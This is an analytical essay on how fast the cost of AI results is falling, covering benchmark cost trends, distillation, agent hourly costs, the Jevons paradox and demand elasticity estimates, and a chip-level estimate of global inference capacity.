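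The software result is the weakest of the three. It rests on 13 data points, which are compatible with prices falling 32-fold a year or rising by nearly half. It also matters most for agents, because SWE-bench Verified is the only one of the three tests on which models work in many steps.

Gundlach and colleagues gave three reasons why their rates are much lower than the per-token rates. They counted the extra tokens that reasoning models write. Their data began in 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They also had nearly ten times as many models per benchmark.

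Later data show a somewhat faster fall. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. The cost fell by 47 percent a quarter, or by a factor of 13 a year. It fell more slowly for games (a factor of 7 to 10 a year) and faster for mathematics (16 to 19). The full report, Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), dates the measured trend from 2023.

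Their most striking example is the cost of scoring 75 percent on GPQA Diamond. An OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 reached that score for about 30 cents per question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for 0.04 cents. That is a 725-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, well above their own average. *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by the software company CatalystNeuro, put the yearly fall at about 30-fold, using cost-per-task figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

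Much of the spread between these estimates comes from differences in how recently models first reached each performance level. According to Roodman and Bye, the cost of a newly reached level falls by a factor of 75 a year at first, and by a factor of 4.7 a year two years later. They suggest that a company with the only model at some level can charge a premium until competitors arrive. Gundlach and colleagues saw a similar pattern across scores. On GPQA Diamond, the cost of the highest band of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while that of the lowest band fell by a factor of only 1.7. A study with many recent, high scores will therefore find a faster fall than one with many old, low scores. Assuming that a new model's first-year price cuts will continue for several years would greatly overstate how cheap it becomes.

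None of these studies includes the cost of checking results, because benchmarks come with answer keys. When a person has to check the work, the cost per useful result falls more slowly than any of these rates. Eventually it hardly falls at all unless models also fail less often or checking gets cheaper.

### How much of the fall helps someone with a fixed stock of chips

A price can fall without any saving in computing, because the seller may accept a smaller profit or run the model on better hardware. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate these causes by looking at open-weight models. Any company with suitable chips can sell access to such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it.

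One paper found that, for the best-value open-weight models, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 4.6 a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7 on the mock AIME. After adjusting for hardware, which it assumed gets about 30 percent cheaper each year for the same performance, the paper found that costs fell by a factor of roughly three a year on both tests. It attributed this remaining fall to better algorithms in a broad sense, including better training data and distillation. Closed models' prices fell faster, especially in mathematics, and the paper attributed the difference to growing competition among sellers.

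Someone who buys tokens on the open market benefits from the full 5- to 10-fold fall in price, but someone with a fixed stock of chips benefits only from better algorithms, because smaller profit margins and newer hardware don't make an old chip do more work. Better algorithms let the same chips produce about three times as many results of the same quality each year. That figure is rough, with an interval of about 1.5 to 7. It also assumes that the companies selling access to open-weight models kept similar margins throughout, which is doubtful in a young market where investors cover many companies' losses.

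### How a model learns to use fewer tokens

Tokens are getting cheaper, and newer models can often reach an old score with fewer of them. Epoch AI gives the example of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens at high effort to get roughly 27 percent of them right. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached about the same score at low effort with 5 million.

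GPT-5.2 used more than eight times fewer tokens than o4-mini, but the total cost fell only threefold, so each token must have cost nearly three times as much. Someone who looked only at the price per token would have concluded that this kind of mathematics was getting more expensive. A threefold fall in eight months is equivalent to about fivefold in a year, which is at the lower end of Gundlach and colleagues' range.

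Distillation is one way to make old capabilities cheaper. A large model solves many problems and writes out its reasoning. The developer discards the attempts that end in a wrong answer, then trains a smaller model to reproduce the rest token by token. The smaller model does less computation per token, so its tokens are cheaper. DeepSeek made its six small versions of R1 this way.

Copying alone doesn't shorten the reasoning, though, because a small model that learns from 10,000-token solutions will write solutions of that length. To get shorter ones, a developer can have the large model solve each problem several times and train the small model on only the shortest correct solution. Much of a long chain of reasoning is dead ends and repeated checks, and a model that has learned which approach works can skip many of them.

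Another method is to penalise long answers during reinforcement learning. The reward might be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus λ for every thousand tokens. Suppose a model gets an easy problem right 90 percent of the time with 10,000 tokens and 88 percent of the time with 2,000. With λ = 0.01, the average reward is 0.80 for the long answer and 0.86 for the short one, so training favours the short one. On a hard problem, the same model might succeed 60 percent of the time with 20,000 tokens and 20 percent with 2,000. The average reward is then 0.40 for the long answer and 0.18 for the short one, so the model keeps reasoning at length. But if the developer raises λ to 0.03, those rewards fall to 0 and 0.14, and the model learns to stop early on the problems where reasoning helped most.

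Models can also do more work in a single pass through their layers, so they have fewer intermediate steps to write down. Epoch AI notes that this ability seems to be growing exponentially, though it may depend on larger models, which need more computing for each token. That would fit the comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5.2, in which GPT-5.2 used fewer but more expensive tokens. Anthropic substantially shortened its models' reasoning between Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.

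These methods may help less in practice than on tests. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which a model can't do general agent work, however well its developer distils it. Heavily distilled models also seem to do unusually well on benchmarks but break down more easily on unfamiliar tasks. If so, the price of a benchmark score falls faster than the price of the work it is supposed to represent.

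For distillation to work, someone must also first build the stronger model and pay for the long solutions it generates. Distillation makes a result cheap after the most advanced models can already do better.

### The price of the best available result

The cost of achieving record scores has risen instead. Gundlach and colleagues tracked the record-holding models on each of three tests and found that the cost of running them rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The estimate comes from only seven models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other tests, so the exact rates mean little, though the direction is clearer. The cost per correct answer must have risen too, because a model that improves from 50 to 90 percent correct gets only 1.8 times as many answers right, which is too few to offset even a threefold rise in cost.

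Both trends can hold at once. In the paper's illustration, the price of inference falls tenfold, but improving the record by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference. Setting the new record then costs ten times as much as setting the old one did, while matching the old record costs a tenth of what it used to.

They also estimated how much of the progress came from spending more on each run. On GPQA Diamond, the record score rose 48 percent faster than cost-adjusted scores, and progress had levelled off among models below a fixed budget. On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, the record rose only 14 and 12 percent faster, respectively. A budget of \$0.10 on the mock AIME achieved about the same result as \$1 had three months earlier. So progress in mathematics and programming depended much less on rising budgets, possibly because developers improved those skills through reinforcement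 learning, which doesn't in itself make a model more expensive to run.

The average cost of a test run, whether or not it set a record, hardly changed on SWE-bench Verified, although some models cost thousands of dollars to test. On GPQA Diamond, the average rose. Developers and their customers had spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

The most extreme case is ARC-AGI, a test of small puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of a grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. Gundlach and colleagues report that in December 2024 OpenAI spent about \$3,000 per task to run its new model o3 on the test at the high setting. Most people can solve such puzzles for far less, so no customer would have bought the answers at this price. The runs were worth the money to OpenAI because they showed that more inference could solve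 puzzles that earlier models had failed. If the cost of the same result then fell 5- to 10-fold each year, it would be \$300 to \$600 after one year and \$30 to \$120 after two.

### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Puzzles and exam questions are a poor guide to long jobs, so the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, compared the cost of agents with the amount of human work they replace. He used a chart from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Ord divided the cost of reaching a given horizon by its length to get an hourly cost.

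Each model has what he calls a sweet spot, where its hourly cost is lowest. That cost ranged from \$0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to \$40 for o3, compared with \$120 for a human software engineer. Beyond the sweet spot, extra spending lengthens the horizon less and less. GPT-5 cost about \$13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and \$120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost \$350 an hour.

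Failures raise the cost further. At \$350 an hour, an attempt at a 90-minute task costs \$525. Half of the attempts fail, so each success costs \$1,050 on average. The engineer would charge \$180 for the same task.

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, and Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" of exponentially rising hourly costs at the frontier. He acknowledged that the chart covered few models, that he did not plot cost against release date, and that METR seems to have estimated the costs of the newer OpenAI models from those of o1, which was unusually expensive. The newer models may have been several times cheaper than estimated, and they account for much of the upward trend.

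The method may also overstate the cost of agent work. METR estimates a model's horizon from its results on tasks of many lengths, so a success on a four-hour task can lengthen a 90-minute horizon. A budget large enough for the four-hour task then counts as the price of 90 minutes of work, though most 90-minute tasks may need only a small part of it. Ord's figures at the full horizon are therefore better read as upper limits, and they don't establish that an hour of agent work has been getting more expensive.

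Even if the hourly cost of agents stays constant, longer jobs would affect the demand for chips. A job ten times as long would cost ten times as much, leaving agents no less competitive with people than before, but it would use about ten times as much computing.

Ord has also argued, in a separate piece that Epoch AI discusses, that frontier results will stay expensive. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the model's AIME score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. Developers would then have to keep improving their models mainly through longer, more expensive inference runs.

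Epoch AI agreed that harder tasks often need more steps and that these are expensive at first. It doubted the 10,000-fold figure, which depends on a few points read off charts with no numbers on the horizontal axis. It also pointed to a newer training method that gained more than twice as much accuracy from the same increase in computing. Its main objection was that Ord had looked only at the best models of their time. In its example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model might cost \$50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If the price then fell at the fastest rate Epoch AI considers likely, the same job would cost \$5,000 a year later and \$500 after two years.

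The prices businesses pay suggest that many of them don't need the best model for most of their work. Fortune (2026) published data from Ramp, a company that manages corporate spending, showing that the average price American businesses pay for a million tokens fell from a peak of \$1.15 in March 2026 to \$0.68 in September. Between early August and September, the share of usage going to frontier models fell from about 53 to 45 percent, so part of the fall in the average price must come from customers switching to cheaper models rather than from price cuts. The figures don't show how many tokens a finished piece of work took, so we can't tell from them whether it became cheaper.

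### How long a result stays expensive

On tests, a result of fixed quality gets about 5 to 13 times cheaper each year, although the evidence for agents' work is poor and checking results slows the fall. The claim that reasoning has stopped useful results from getting cheaper is therefore wrong in general, but it holds for the best results available at a given time, which need more and more computing when they first appear. Each of these is expensive only for a while, and how long depends on how fast its price falls.

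An actor that can afford only a tenth or a hundredth of what the leading company spends on each result has to wait for the cost to fall. The table shows how long that wait is at different rates of decline.

| Yearly fall in cost | Wait for a tenfold fall | Wait for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times (algorithms only) | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 years | 2.0 years |
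| 13 times | 0.9 years | 1.8 years |

The bottom three rows apply to someone who can buy tokens at market prices. The top row applies to someone who has a fixed stock of chips but can use every improvement in algorithms, in practice through good open-weight models or published methods. If that person has only a tenth of the computing needed per result, they would have to wait about two years. The wait would be shorter for a brand-new capability if the rapid early fall in price that Roodman and Bye found comes from better algorithms, but not if it comes from companies giving up their early premium.

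## Does cheaper AI increase total computing?

If a result takes a tenth of the computing it used to, people need far fewer chips to get the results they get now, but they may also want many more results. Whether total computing rises or falls depends on which effect is larger, and economists have argued about that since the nineteenth century.

### Jevons and coal

In *The Coal Question* (1865), a book about how long Britain's coal would last, the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that better steam engines would use up the supply faster, though some of his contemporaries expected them to stretch it. An engine that burns less coal for the same work makes steam power cheaper, so more mines, mills and railways adopt it, and the added engines burn more coal than the improved efficiency saves. Jevons's best example was the Scottish iron industry, which cut the coal it used per ton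 of iron to less than a third. Its total coal use then rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Two papers, *Photons = Tokens* (2026) and *Position* (2026), apply this argument to AI, with tokens in the place of coal.

Economists call the extra use a rebound, and most rebounds are partial. Suppose a new algorithm halves the computing needed per result. If people buy 50 percent more results, total computing still falls by a quarter, so the rebound offsets half of the saving. In a Jevons effect, total computing rises, which here would require people to buy more than twice as many results. Growth in token use after a price cut doesn't establish a Jevons effect, though people often call it one, because token use also grows in a partial rebound.

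### The condition

Let each result take *c* units of computing, and let customers buy *Q* results at a price *p*. Total computing is *c* × *Q*. Now efficiency improves by a factor *e* (a number such as 10), so each result takes *c*/*e*. If sellers pass on the whole saving, the price falls to *p*/*e*. With a constant price elasticity of demand ε, customers buy *Q* × *e*^ε results. The new total is

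(*c*/*e*) × *Q* × *e*^ε = *c* × *Q* × *e*^(ε − 1)

After a tenfold gain in efficiency, total computing rises to about 3.2 times its old level if ε is 1.5, stays the same if ε is 1, and falls to 0.4 times if ε is 0.6, even though people then buy four times as many results.

Total spending, *p* × *Q*, changes by the same factor. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) and *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) therefore state the condition in terms of spending, which rises when prices fall if ε is above one.

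Total computing can grow even while spending shrinks, if prices fall faster than the computing needed per result. If the computing per result falls by a factor *a* and the price by a factor *b*, total computing is multiplied by *b*^ε/*a*. Gundlach and colleagues, discussed in the previous section, found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year, with better algorithms accounting for only about a threefold fall. At those rates, total computing grows if ε is above roughly 0.7 (for a fivefold price fall) or 0.5 (for a tenfold one). The rest of the price fall came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins, which increase demand without reducing the computing per result, though margins can't keep shrinking forever.

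### Why growing use proves little

The consulting firm Bain found that the price of tokens halved between December 2024 and December 2025 while the number used rose 5.5-fold, according to *Tokens are getting cheaper, but companies are spending even more on AI* (Rogelberg, 2026). Spending therefore rose 2.75-fold. If the price cut caused all of the growth in use, the elasticity of demand is about 2.5, which would be a very large Jevons effect.

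But models also became more capable that year, and more companies adopted them. If use would have grown 2.75-fold at unchanged prices, the price cut explains only the remaining doubling, and the elasticity is exactly one. If use would have grown fourfold, the elasticity is below 0.5. Bain attributed the growth to three causes, which are only partly responses to price: companies upgrade to newer models instead of keeping the savings, agents use more tokens per query, and teams hand over bigger jobs once they trust the technology.

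Economists call this an identification problem, because several causes changed at once and the totals don't show how much each contributed. Jevons's Scottish example has the same weakness. Britain was building its railways in those years and would have needed a great deal of iron even if iron had not become cheaper to make.

In the fourfold case, if prices followed costs, total computing rose 2.75-fold, but it would have risen fourfold without the efficiency gain. Efficiency therefore reduced the demand for chips, although an observer would have seen tokens get cheaper and total computing grow.

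Forecasts of chip demand depend heavily on why AI use is growing. Goldman Sachs expects token consumption to grow 24-fold through 2030 as agents spread, according to The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter. If falling prices drive that growth and demand is elastic, each more efficient algorithm increases the need for chips. If new abilities and new customers drive it, a more efficient algorithm reduces the need for chips, and growth slows once most companies have adopted AI. Chip demand also depends on how much computing each token requires. With 24 times as many tokens and a tenth of the computing per token, total computing would grow only 2.4-fold.

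### An index of prices, read as an index of spending

In June 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, published what looked like direct evidence that cheaper AI increases total computing. *Cheaper Tokens, Bigger Bills* (Slok, 2026) reported that an index from the data company Silicon Data had roughly doubled since late 2025, although the price of a token had fallen by more than 90 percent since 2023. Slok described the index as tracking total spending on language models, and he called the result "Jevons paradox in action". Rogelberg repeated the claim in *Fortune* five days later.

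The price fall began in 2023 and the rise began in late 2025, so the two can't be matched unless prices were still falling quickly by then, and they may not have been. Divergent Compute's *Jevons or DWDM?*, a newsletter article about the AI building boom, put the fall in effective token prices during 2026 at only about 6 percent.

A worse problem is that the index can double without any change in total spending. The note under Slok's own chart describes it as a price per million tokens, and Salas explains in *LLM Token Expenditure Index*, a post on a forum for British investment professionals, that it averages the prices of more than 400 models, weighted by how much customers spend on each. Its rise suggests that customers moved to more expensive models, which doesn't look like a response to cheap tokens.

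Because the index weights prices by spending, it also changes little when customers buy more cheap tokens. Suppose they buy 90 million tokens at \$1 per million and 10 million at \$10. The average price is \$1.90 per million, but the average weighted by spending is \$5.74. If they then buy another 100 million tokens at \$0.10 per million, the simple average falls to \$1.00, while the weighted average falls only to \$5.46. This may be one reason why YipitData, another data company, found that average prices on OpenRouter fell by about 15 percent in the first three months of 2026. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models, and its customers watch prices closely.

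Long-run price figures hide similar differences. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traced a 600-fold fall, from \$60 per million input tokens for GPT-3 in June 2020 to \$0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Prices halved every 1.1 years among cheap models and every 1.55 years among mid-priced ones, but the most expensive models showed no steady decline. These halving times probably understate the fall, because Du grouped the models partly by price, with \$5 as the floor for the top group, so a type of model that becomes cheap drops out of its group. The paper also reports an elasticity of 0.432, but this relates the training costs of 18 models to the prices their developers charged, so it doesn't measure demand.

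Some of the best models have become more expensive. The investor Tomasz Tunguz noted that the price of output from Google's leading model rose from \$1.50 to \$12 per million tokens over four generations. Customers who upgraded were paying for greater ability.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Measuring the elasticity requires price changes that are unrelated to a model's quality or to the general growth of AI. Nearly all published attempts use data from OpenRouter, whose customers are mostly app developers and young companies, so the results may not hold for large firms or chatbot users.

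The simplest way to estimate how price affects AI use is to compare models. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Midha and colleagues (2026) compared the price and use of each model on OpenRouter and found that a 10 percent lower price went with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use, an elasticity of 0.05 to 0.07. They described demand as fairly insensitive to price but did not claim to have measured cause and effect. The comparison can't measure it, because better models cost more and attract more use, which hides the effect of price. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost 13 times as much as Gemini 2.0 Flash but handled about one and a half times as many tokens. Qwen 2 7B, a small open-weight model, was much cheaper than either, and hardly anyone used it. Claude's use might still have risen a lot if Anthropic had halved its price.

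Demirer and colleagues took a better approach by comparing companies that sell access to the same open-weight model at different prices. They used 32,539 daily observations, each covering one company's sales of one model, and related the tokens sold to price, speed and maximum input length. Without allowing for differences between models, they estimated a price elasticity of 0.55. When they compared sellers of the same model, the estimate rose to 1.08. Their preferred version also allowed for lasting differences between sellers and daily swings in each model's popularity, and gave 1.11. Its 95 percent interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so the elasticity could be below or above one.

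Even if the estimate of 1.11 were precise, it would not establish a Jevons effect, because it counts customers who switch from one seller to another. If one of ten companies cuts its price and takes business from the other nine, its own sales jump while total use hardly changes. Demirer and colleagues concluded that the elasticity of the whole market must be well below their estimate, and that a Jevons effect was unlikely in the short run. They left the long run open, since companies take time to decide how to use AI, and few would rebuild a product because one seller was cheaper for a day. The estimate is also surprisingly low for sellers of the same model, which suggests that many customers don't react to daily price changes at all.

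In *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, a student paper from New York University, Lisk (2026) grouped models by developer and type and followed them for 27 weeks. The average elasticity was 0.78, assuming that the whole market was twice the size of what he observed on OpenRouter. That assumption was a guess, and when he used one and a half times instead, the elasticity was 1.10.

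The table shows what each estimate would mean for total computing if it held for the whole market and prices followed costs.

| Estimate | Elasticity | Total computing after a tenfold efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Aubakirova and colleagues, across models | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.1 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, no allowance for model quality | 0.55 | 0.4 times |
| Lisk, larger assumed market | 0.78 | 0.6 times |
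| Lisk, smaller assumed market | 1.10 | 1.3 times |
| Demirer and colleagues, preferred version | 1.11 | 1.3 times |

One arbitrary assumption in Lisk's paper is enough to turn a 40 percent fall in computing into a 26 percent rise.

A large discount in the summer of 2026 came closer to an experiment. On 9 July, OpenAI launched three versions of GPT-5.6, called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Sol the most expensive and Luna the least. From 27 July to 14 August, OpenRouter's customers got half off Terra and Luna. On 30 July, OpenAI also cut its own price for Luna by 80 percent and for Terra by 20 percent, so for most of the period Luna cost 90 percent less than at launch and Terra 60 percent less. According to OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox*, daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra, compared with 1.1-fold for Sol, which had no discount. These figures imply elasticities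 of about 1.1 for Luna and 1.9 for Terra.

As in Demirer and colleagues' data, some of this was switching. OpenRouter calculated that about three quarters of the market share gained by Terra and Luna came from rival developers. But developers can lose share without losing usage, and the rivals' models handled slightly more tokens than before, so many of the extra tokens were probably new to OpenRouter. Some of those may have come from customers who would otherwise have bought directly from OpenAI, where the half-price offer did not apply.

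When the offer ended, the price of both models doubled, yet average daily use over the next six days was 38 percent higher than during the discount. Six days is too short to conclude much, but the models were evidently still gaining users for reasons other than price.

Lisk found the same pattern on a larger scale. Between August 2025 and February 2026, weekly use of the models he followed tripled, while each model's price hardly changed. Demirer and colleagues also found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat through 2025. Most of the growth in that period must have come from something other than cheaper tokens.

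But customers did get more for their money. On the capability index that Demirer and colleagues used, the median token bought in January 2025 came from a model scoring 0.30, and by the end of the year the figure was 0.44. When a model can do a job that no model could do before, the price of having AI do that job has in effect fallen from infinity. So some of the growth that seems to come from new abilities is also a response to cheaper useful results, and an elasticity measured per token doesn't capture that response.

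### Redesigning products around cheap tokens

The strongest theoretical reason to expect a Jevons effect is that companies may redesign their products over several years as inference gets cheaper. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) argues that companies not only run their existing products more often but also redesign them to use longer reasoning, more context and more calls to tools.

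In their model, a company chooses how elaborate to make its agent. A more elaborate agent works better, with diminishing returns, but uses proportionally more tokens. When tokens get cheaper, the best choice shifts towards a more elaborate one. The elasticity then has two parts:

ε = growth in the number of tasks + growth in tokens per task

with each measured as the percentage rise per one percent fall in price. Suppose a one percent price cut leads to 0.6 percent more tasks. Demand is elastic overall if companies also use more than 0.4 percent more tokens on each. These parts correspond to the first two terms of the identity in the opening section, so the two versions of the argument that chips matter more can reinforce each other.

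Zhang and Zhang put the elasticity at 1.42, which would mean 2.6 times as much computing after a tenfold efficiency gain. They got this number by halving the price of tokens in a simulation of 50 companies. Reasoning depth rose by 45 percent, memory by 38 percent and tool use by 25 percent. They chose the parameters themselves, including one that makes advanced agents use ten times as many tokens as a simple prompt. The result therefore shows only that their assumptions can produce a Jevons effect, although they describe it as empirical confirmation. *Photons = Tokens* simply assumes an elasticity above one, asserting that every tenfold fall in cost expands the market more than tenfold.

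The mechanism is plausible and fits the test runs in the previous section, whose average cost did not fall as tokens got cheaper. But developers competing for high scores care less about cost than most customers do.

Pricing could weaken the effect. According to Fortune, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, would like business customers to pay only for completed work. A seller who earns a fixed fee per job keeps whatever it saves on tokens, so it has less reason to make its agents more elaborate once they do the job well enough.

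### What could hold demand back

Cheaper tokens raise demand less when tokens are a small part of a task's cost. *The Headless Firm* (2026) points out that for signing contracts or settling payments, the expected cost of mistakes is far greater than the cost of computing, and cheaper tokens don't reduce it. Suppose a task costs \$1 in tokens and \$10 in checking. If the task comes to need a tenth of the computing and its token cost falls to match, the total cost drops from \$11 to \$10.10, or by 8 percent. Even with a high demand elasticity of two, customers buy only 19 percent more, and total computing falls to about an eighth of what it was. If models can also do the checking reliably, computing replaces paid work and total computing could rise a great deal.

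Company budgets are another limit. Rogelberg reports that Uber used up its AI budget for the year in four months and then capped spending at \$1,500 per employee a month. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) describes companies curbing their use as bills rose. A customer who always spends the whole budget has an elasticity of exactly one, which is the threshold for a Jevons effect. When tokens get ten times cheaper, that customer buys ten times as many, and if prices follow costs, total computing stays the same. Subscriptions can work the same way. When OpenAI cut the price of Luna, it left subscription fees and quotas unchanged but made each use of the model count less toward the quota, so subscribers could do more for the same monthly payment.

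Budgets can also grow. Bain's analysts imagine companies that spend 30 percent of their operating costs on tokens and 70 percent on staff. If AI does work that companies now pay people for, the limit on AI spending is the wage bill, which is much larger than any software budget. But that growth depends on what AI can do as well as its price.

Demand for AI could also saturate once people have as much as they can use. Tunguz thought he saw signs of this at Google in 2025. The company's monthly token count rose from 480 trillion in May to 980 trillion in July and 1,300 trillion in the autumn, so the average monthly increase fell from about 250 trillion to 107 trillion. Three data points from a single company can't establish a trend. Saturation is also easier to imagine for a fixed task than for AI in general. A company needs only so many translations of its manual, but an agent that can work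 for a day instead of an hour makes new uses possible.

A more immediate limit on computing is that customers switch to small models. Tunguz's *Honestly, Who Buys SOTA?* found that 84 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models below the state of the art. The six most used of these delivered about 77 percent of the best model's performance at 2.5 percent of its price. Token counts therefore exaggerate the demand for computing. *OpenRouter Provider Economics* (2026), by the cost-tracking company Vantage, estimates that the small model GPT-6 Luna accounted for 49 percent of OpenAI's tokens on OpenRouter between July and November 2026, but only 1.9 percent of its revenue there. If prices are even a rough guide to computing, about half of those tokens needed very little of it.

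Lisk found that this kind of switching has limits. When the price of one group of models changed, customers were about 15 times more likely to switch between open-weight models or between closed models than from one type to the other. But his data end in February 2026, and by August Ars Technica was reporting that Chinese developers were winning over customers in Silicon Valley and Europe.

Some of today's demand may depend on prices that won't last. Sellers who accept losses to win customers increase use without any gain in efficiency. When OpenAI cut Luna's price, Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted the pressure from cheap Chinese models, and Tunguz could not tell whether the cut reflected a breakthrough in costs or a push for market share. The programmer Simon Willison reported that Google planned to double the prices of two Gemini 4 models on 1 December 2026. If prices elsewhere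 rise to match costs, use will shrink or grow more slowly. This effect is larger when demand is more elastic, so people who expect a strong Jevons effect have the most reason to worry about subsidies.

### The fibre-optic comparison

Telecommunications companies faced a similar question around 2000. According to Divergent Compute, they borrowed about half a trillion dollars between 1996 and 2001 to lay optical fibre, expecting the internet to grow. During the same years, they adopted equipment that sends many colours of light down one fibre at once, which multiplied the capacity of existing cable by 10 to 100. Internet traffic kept growing through the crash that followed, but capacity grew faster than income, much of the fibre stayed unused, and investors lost more than \$2 trillion.

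Traffic corresponds to tokens, fibre to chips, and the new equipment to efficient algorithms. Demand rose as prices fell, but too little and too slowly. This was a partial rebound on a huge scale, and companies made its effects worse by building for a larger one.

Divergent Compute proposes to test whether AI revenue grows more than tenfold when prices fall tenfold. That test is much too demanding because it requires an elasticity above two, whereas any revenue growth caused by the price fall already implies an elasticity above one. The main difficulty is establishing that the price fall caused the growth, because AI revenue has grown severalfold for all of the reasons above.

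The comparison with fibre has weak points. Better ways of sending light through a cable made each bit cheaper but no more useful, whereas the discoveries that make old AI results cheap also help developers produce new ones. Fibre lasts for decades, while companies typically write off AI chips over about five years, so a surplus of chips would disappear sooner if companies stopped buying. In the comparison's favour, much of the capacity that companies ordered in 2024 and 2025 has yet to arrive, and Divergent Compute reports that one of the largest cloud companies has begun renting out chips it doesn't need.

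A glut of AI chips would also hurt their owners and help anyone free to buy or rent them, just as the collapse in fibre prices ruined investors but helped anyone who wanted to send data. A country under export controls may not be free to buy or rent the chips, so it might not benefit.

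## Is the world short of inference compute?

Fast-growing demand leads to a shortage only if supply grows more slowly. Strictly, a shortage means that customers want more at the current price than sellers can provide, so some wait, hit a quota or go without. If sellers instead raise the price until the queue disappears, computing is expensive but available to anyone who pays. Knowing how much inference the world's chips could do helps in judging how close the world is to either situation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated this amount, starting from the hardware.

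Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second the model Kimi K2.6 could generate if it ran on every GB200 and GB300 chip that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025. These roughly 3.4 million chips made up about 40 percent of the world's AI computing power, and Epoch AI assumed they were all in racks of 72. Kimi K2.6 is an open-weight Chinese model about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

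### Reading, writing and batching

A model first reads the whole input (prefill), then writes its answer one token at a time (decoding). During prefill, it stores the intermediate results that providers cache between an agent's turns.

In both stages, the chips fetch the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion weights, which take up 500 gigabytes in the compressed form Epoch AI assumed. A GB200 rack can move 576 terabytes a second between its memory and its processors (its memory bandwidth), so fetching all the weights once takes about 0.9 milliseconds.

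When the rack reads an input of 8,000 tokens, it processes them together and fetches the weights only once. The arithmetic takes about 1 millisecond. If 100 users send such inputs at the same time, the arithmetic takes 100 milliseconds, but the rack still fetches the weights only once. Processor speed therefore limits how fast the rack can read inputs.

Writing is different because each new token depends on the one before, so the rack has to fetch the weights again for every token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 fetches, or almost 0.9 seconds. With a single user, the processors would be idle nearly all of that time, because memory bandwidth limits the speed of writing.

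Operators get around this by batching, which means serving many users together. One fetch of the weights can then produce the next token for all of them. The rack must also fetch each user's own stored results, but with inputs of 8,000 tokens this adds only about half a millisecond per user over the whole answer. Operators can also use the idle processors to read the next batch of inputs while the rack writes the current answers. The time for a batch of *B* users is then the longer of the time for arithmetic and the time for moving data:

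time = max(1.5*B*, 869 + 0.5*B*) milliseconds

The two are equal at 869 users. Up to that point, each extra user adds to the rack's total output. Beyond it, the processors are fully busy, so each extra user only slows the others down.

| Users in the batch | Time for 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
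| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

These are ideal figures, but they show why large providers have such an advantage. A full rack costs about the same to buy as a rack with one user, but it produces almost 600 times as many tokens.

Most providers probably also use speculative decoding. A small model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them in one pass, which saves a fetch for each correct prediction. According to Epoch AI, this makes writing about three times as fast when memory bandwidth is the limit, and multiplies total output by 1.6 to 2 once reading is included.

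### From one rack to the world

Epoch AI's formulas gave a little over 600,000 output tokens per second for one GB200 rack, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output per request. Real hardware is slower, so Epoch AI compared its predictions with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which seems to have the same design, from a public collection by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. The predictions fit best with processors at 65 percent of their rated speed, memory at 30 percent, and a delay of 5 milliseconds per token. These adjustments lowered the estimate to about 400,000 tokens per second. It is still an extrapolation, because even the fastest test runs used systems much smaller than a full rack.

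Longer inputs reduce output in both stages. The model compares each token with all the earlier ones while reading, so this part of the arithmetic grows with the square of the input's length. The rack also has to fetch more stored results per user for each new token it writes. With inputs of 25,000 tokens, about the average for coding agents, 130 users are enough to keep the processors fully busy, compared with 869 before.

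The table gives Epoch AI's totals for all 3.4 million chips. The last column adds the input tokens the chips would process in the same second.

| Input per request (output always 1,000 tokens) | Output tokens per second | Input and output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 180 billion |
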